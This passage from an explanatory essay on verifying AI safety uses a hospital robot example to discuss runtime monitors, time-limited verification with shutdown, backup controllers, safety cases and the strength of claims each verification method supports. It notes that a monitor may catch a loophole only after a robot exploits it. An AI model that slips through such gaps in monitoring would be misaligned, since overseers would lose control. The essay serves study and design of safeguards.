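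The reply relies on further safeguards to catch such errors. A monitor can switch the system to a more cautious policy when events depart from the model's predictions. Developers can also verify the system's behavior over a short period and shut it down when the period ends unless they have verified it again. In another design, a simple backup controller must always be able to bring the system back to safety, and the verifier checks only that the next few steps preserve this ability. Such a check would stop the hospital robot from choosing "short", because once the robot reached the door, no backup controller could prevent it from drifting into the ward.

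These safeguards are worth having, but the last two depend on the same world model, and a monitor may notice the side door only when a robot goes through it. Hatfield-Dodds is therefore right that the problem moves to the model. Moving it there helps a great deal in a corridor with a few doors, but much less when a system talks to millions of people whose reactions nobody can list. The question remains open for reinforcement learning too. Marzari and colleagues note that most verification methods assume known or accurately approximated dynamics, and they ask whether guarantees should cover a policy, the policy together with its environment, or a range of environments.

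### Putting the premises into an assurance case

Engineers in other industries have long had to combine proofs, tests and judgment, and they do so in an assurance case, called a safety case when it concerns safety. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and some AI companies now include them in their safety policies.

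The hospital could structure its case around the five premises, recording its evidence under each one and explaining why that evidence supports the premise. Feakins and colleagues criticize a published template for AI systems because it attaches evidence to a claim without this explanation. If the evidence is a printout showing a probability of 0, for instance, the hospital would still need to explain why that result means patients' privacy is secure.

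They also argue that safety cases for advanced AI concentrate too much on the moment of release. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests before release are only part of the evidence. The hospital's case should therefore begin with design choices, such as whether the robot needs the option "short". Staff should keep the case up to date until the last robot leaves service, because any of its premises can become false.

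The main danger is what safety engineers call "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues discuss a related objection by Greenblatt, who thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. They reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development. The hospital could reduce the danger by paying an outside team to search for violations and publishing whatever the team finds.

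### What each method allows the hospital to claim

An assurance case must also state how strong a guarantee each result provides. Marzari and colleagues classify verification methods by whether they are sound, complete or probabilistic. A sound method never certifies a false property, and a complete one can always determine whether the property holds. An exact check is sound and complete for the model it analyzes, apart from numerical error. An over-approximation is sound but may be inconclusive, and sampling provides a guarantee only at a stated confidence.

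The table gives the strongest claim each method supports. For any of these claims to support an ethical conclusion, the forbidden states must also capture the norm, and the labels or the people counting violations must identify those states correctly.

| Method | If the result is favorable | If it is unfavorable | What a claim about the building also requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check | "In this model, the robot never enters the ward." | "In this model, the robot enters the ward on 1 in 4,600 deliveries." | For "never", no missing transitions; for a probability, accurate numbers too; the same policy; a correct checker |
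| Over-approximation | "Nothing this model allows leads to the ward, so the robot never enters it." | "The robot may or may not enter the ward." | A model that allows everything the robot and building can do; a correct checker |
| Sampling, 1,000 real deliveries | "With 95% confidence, the robot enters the ward on at most 3 in 1,000 deliveries." | "With 95% confidence, the robot exceeds the limit." | Independent runs under the same conditions as real use; the same policy |
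| Search that isn't exhaustive | "This search found no violation." | "The robot can enter the ward, as this run shows." | For a violation, a replay showing that the run can really happen |
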